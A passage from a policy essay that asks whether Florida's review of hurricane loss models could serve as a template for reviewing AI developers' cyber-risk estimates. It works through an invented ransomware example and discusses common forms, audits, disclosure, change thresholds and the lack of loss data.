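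In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available in October 2025 raised the expected loss. They lowered it in the other two, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attributed this to the language model's estimates, in which AI tools sometimes hindered skilled attackers, and to its ranges, which tended to be narrower than the original ones. The narrower ranges removed some of the very high values that pull up an average.

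The second reason is a flaw in the method, and a logic test like those in Florida's Standard A-8 would have drawn attention to it. A reviewer could require that, all else equal, the expected loss must not fall when attackers get a more capable system, and ask for an explanation wherever it does. The team disclosed these problems and advised against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### An invented example: two developers, one form

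Suppose a regulator asks two AI developers to complete the same form for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies in one country. Each developer reports the yearly losses with and without its system. The figures in this example are invented.

| Entry on the form | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the developer's system** | | |
| Attempts per year | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 5% |
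| Loss per success | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| Yearly loss | $100 million | $150 million |
| **With the developer's system** | | |
| Attempts per year | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| Chance of success | 8% | 6% |
| Loss per success | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| Yearly loss | $240 million | $270 million |
| **Added loss** | **$140 million** | **$120 million** |

On the full form, Developer A's system appears more dangerous than Developer B's. A expects its system to multiply losses by 2.4, and B expects its system to multiply them by 1.8. B's added loss is nearly as high as A's only because B started from a higher baseline. If each company published only the added loss, the two systems would look about equally dangerous.

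Both baselines describe the same country before either system exists, so they should match. Since they differ, at least one must be wrong. A implies 100 successful attacks a year and B implies 300. If 280 companies had reported such attacks to the police last year, A's figure would be very hard to defend, since victims are more likely to hide an attack than to invent one.

The regulator could remove this difference by supplying the baseline, much as the Commission gives every modeler the same historical hurricanes. With A's baseline of $100 million, A's system would add $140 million and B's would add $80 million. With B's baseline, they would add $210 million and $120 million. A's system adds 75% more than B's in both cases, so the regulator could compare the systems without first settling the size of the baseline.

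The remaining difference is in the chance of success, which rises from 5% to 8% for A and from 5% to 6% for B. The regulator would want to compare the two systems' scores on the same hacking tests. If A's system does much better, the gap probably reflects a real difference in ability. If the scores are about equal, the companies disagree about what a score means for real attacks, and each would have to justify its view.

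Some errors would not show up in the comparison. Both developers expect attempts to rise by half and the loss per success to stay the same, but they may agree only because they relied on the same consultant. Neither developer allows for a single flaw in popular software that exposes thousands of companies on the same day. Murray and colleagues point out that rare disasters like this can account for much of the expected harm and are hard for experts to estimate. Regulators could therefore also use the form to ask for the yearly chance that losses exceed, say, $1 billion, a measure similar to a probable maximum loss.

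A gap between the two developers' risk estimates would not be a reason to reject either model, since the hurricane models Florida has accepted still differ widely after decades of review.

### Which of Florida's devices would transfer

Nobody appears to have proposed the Florida Commission as an example for AI, so experts have not yet had a chance to criticize the comparison in this section. The closest published proposal comes from insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends that firms such as Moody's RMS, Verisk and CoreLogic (now Cotality) start modeling AI catastrophes, including the risk that one event causes losses for many policyholders at once. The Commission has accepted hurricane models from all three. Murray and colleagues drew on risk assessment in other dangerous industries, such as nuclear power.

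**Common forms** are the easiest device to copy. Companies under the EU code write their own scenarios and choose their own format, so one company's "moderate" may be another's "critical". There is already an American precedent for a shared scenario. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* explains that the Federal Insurance Office asks insurers that cover terrorism to model one particular attack each year, and suggests choosing an attack that involves AI. A form for AI developers would need only broad factors, like those in the invented example, so it would give attackers little help.

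**On-site audits** should also work for AI risk models. Reviewers could trace each number to its source, rerun the simulation and ask the staff who made the judgments to explain them. They could also repeat some of the tests on the AI system. Florida's live runs guard against specially tuned models, but an AI developer could file misleading results without meaning to. A system given poor instructions or too little time will score below its real ability, which would make the risk look smaller than it is. The EU code tells companies to allow for this in their safety margin, but reviewers would learn more by rerunning the test than by reading about the margin.

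The case for closed sessions is stronger for AI than for hurricanes. A hurricane modeler loses money if its damage functions become public, but publishing details of how an AI system helps attackers could cause harm directly. Florida lets reviewers see the secret material but not keep it. The EU instead lets the AI Office keep the full report, redacted only where national security law requires it, and protects the report with confidentiality rules.

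If officials keep the documents, they can compare this year's assumptions with last year's, but someone could leak or steal the documents. If they return everything, as in Florida, they have to rely on memory. The EU approach seems better for AI because the assessments change so often. Either way, a regulator should publish the reasons for its conclusions. The Commission did not do this when its reviewers disagreed about the winds in Verisk's model.

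**Equal disclosure** would only partly work for AI. Asking every company for the same public documents is fair when they sell competing estimates of the same hurricanes. With AI, the product itself may create the risk, and one company's system may be far more dangerous than another's. The EU code asks for more detail when the risk is higher and lets small companies give less. A regulator could combine the two approaches by requiring every developer to publish its method and asking for more evidence from those whose systems perform unusually well on dangerous tasks.

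**Accepting a specific version** makes sense, but a regulator would have to define a version more broadly than Florida does. A hurricane model should give the same results on any platform, so the Commission mainly has to check that nothing has changed. An AI system can become more capable without any change to the underlying model if the company gives it new tools or more computing time per task. An acceptance would therefore have to list the tools, the computing limits and the safeguards against misuse.

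**Thresholds for reporting changes** would need different numbers for different purposes. Suppose Developer A finds an error and raises its estimated chance of success from 8% to 8.1%. Its estimated yearly loss rises from $240 million to $243 million, or 1.25%, which would be enough for suspension under Florida's 1% limit. Suspension over such a small change would be absurd when the estimate could be several times too high or too low.

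A strict limit would still be useful in one case, when a reviewer reruns the calculation with the same inputs and random numbers. The result should match exactly, and a mismatch would mean that the company had filed figures from a different program. For changes to the AI system, the regulator could set a wider limit, such as a 25% rise in the added loss. The EU code requires a new report after "material" changes in a system's abilities or use but doesn't define "material". A company planning such a change must finish the new assessment before it puts the changed version on the market. A numerical limit would leave less room for argument, though a company could be tempted to adjust its judgments to stay just below it.

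### What stands in the way

The biggest obstacle is the lack of data on past losses. The Commission can compare hurricane models with 125 years of storms and billions of dollars in claims. Murray and colleagues found little public information about failed cyberattacks, because criminals do not report them and victims often hide even successful attacks. There are no records of attacks that only a future AI system would make possible.

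The problem is less serious for common crimes than for catastrophes. A modeler can be wrong about a 1-in-100-year hurricane for decades without anyone finding out, but the ransomware model implies 128 successful attacks a year. If the true number were twice that, one year of complete records would show it, because chance alone would rarely move a count of 128 by more than about 25. Those records would still not show how many of the attacks AI had made possible.

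Better incident records would help regulators check developers' risk models. Companies that sign the EU code must report serious incidents involving their systems, including the harm and the chain of events that caused it. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Over several years, these reports could become something like the insurance claims that Florida's reviewers rely on. They would be incomplete, because a company can only report an incident if it learns that its system was involved.

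Attackers also adapt, unlike hurricanes. Sophos, a security company that Murray and colleagues cite, found that the average ransom payment fell from $2 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025. A risk model that matched the 2024 payments would have overestimated the 2025 payments by a factor of two, even if AI had made no difference. Defenders adapt too, often by using AI, and the model leaves this out. A good match with past losses would therefore be weaker evidence of a model's accuracy than it is in Florida.

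AI systems also change too quickly for Florida's procedure. The Commission's current cycle takes about 20 months from new standards to votes on models. Under the EU code, a company must update its report on its most capable systems at least every six months, but it can skip the update if it will release a more capable system within a month. A review on Florida's schedule would often end after the company had replaced the system.

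A regulator could get around this by reviewing the risk model separately from the AI system. Every two years or so, reviewers would examine the method, including how it converts test scores into attempts, chances and losses. For each new release, the developer would run the tests and put the scores into the accepted method, unchanged. The SaferAI model already works roughly this way, because it links each level of performance on a benchmark to a set of estimates. This would stop working once new systems could solve every problem in the benchmark, because scores could no longer rise. The regulator would then need a quick way to approve a harder test. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter recommended something similar for the code itself, with reviews about every two years and emergency updates in rare cases.

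Finding independent reviewers may be harder. The work requires people who understand both AI and the relevant type of harm, and only about a fifth of the experts SaferAI invited agreed to take part. The EU exempts companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator, which suggests that it also expected a shortage.

The number of companies is manageable, however. The drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would face the strictest duties, and Florida reviews six established modelers with a team of eleven. The drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and recommended much higher pay than government jobs normally offer, as the United Kingdom had done for its AI Security Institute. Another option is to use contractors, as Florida does, instead of hiring specialists full time. A regulator would then have to check whether any of them also worked for a developer.

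Finally, acceptance in Florida matters because insurers need an accepted model for their rate filings, and no similar filing exists for AI. If a reviewer rejected a company's risk model under the White House accord, the company could keep selling its system, because the accord is voluntary. The EU has more power, since the code is a way to meet legal duties, but the developer still decides whether to release its system.

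Insurance could give reviews of AI risk models some of the force they lack. If companies that use AI had to insure against the harm it causes, insurers would need to estimate that harm to set their prices, and a regulator could require them to use a reviewed model. Regulators have not gone that far. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests the milder step of commissioning or encouraging insurers to model AI catastrophes. A government could also require a reviewed estimate before a developer releases an AI system, which would be simpler but would give the reviewers far more power than the Commission has.

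### Should anyone put a number on these risks?

A skeptic could accept all of these devices and still think that developers should not produce numerical risk estimates. Almost every important input to an AI risk model is someone's opinion. Multiplying four opinions produces a dollar figure that looks like a measurement, and officials may treat it as one. A company could also choose experts likely to give it a low result. On this view, a regulator should look only at what an AI system can do, set limits on dangerous abilities and require safeguards when a system reaches them. The EU code leaves room for this approach by allowing estimates in words.

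Florida's history supports the skeptic to some extent. The Professional Team could not verify RMS's five-year hurricane rates, partly because of how RMS had collected its experts' opinions. SaferAI's procedure is better documented, with written reasons, ranges and a second round of estimates. But the same reviewers would probably refuse to verify its results too, because there are so few real losses to compare them with.

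Officials and companies still have to judge how much harm is acceptable, even if they leave out the number. A company that releases a system has accepted the likely harm, whether or not it writes the harm down. Murray and colleagues argue that limits on a system's abilities do not measure risk, so nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces it. In the invented example, suppose Developer A's safeguards kept three quarters of attackers from using its system. The added loss would fall from $140 million to about $35 million. A rating of "high" might not change, and the regulator would not know whether the safeguards had been worth requiring.

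Murray and colleagues also argue that publishing numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree. The two developers' forms support this, since the argument quickly moves from which company is more dangerous to how many attacks happen now and what a test score means, both of which people can investigate.

There is therefore a stronger case for recording risk estimates than for relying on them. For now, a regulator could require developers to submit estimates on a common form, have reviewers check the arithmetic and sources, and publish the ranges. It should not use a single figure as a pass mark until there are enough recorded losses to test it. Reviewers could report that a calculation is reproducible and its assumptions are clear without also calling the total "accurate", which is the finding Florida's law requires from the Commission.
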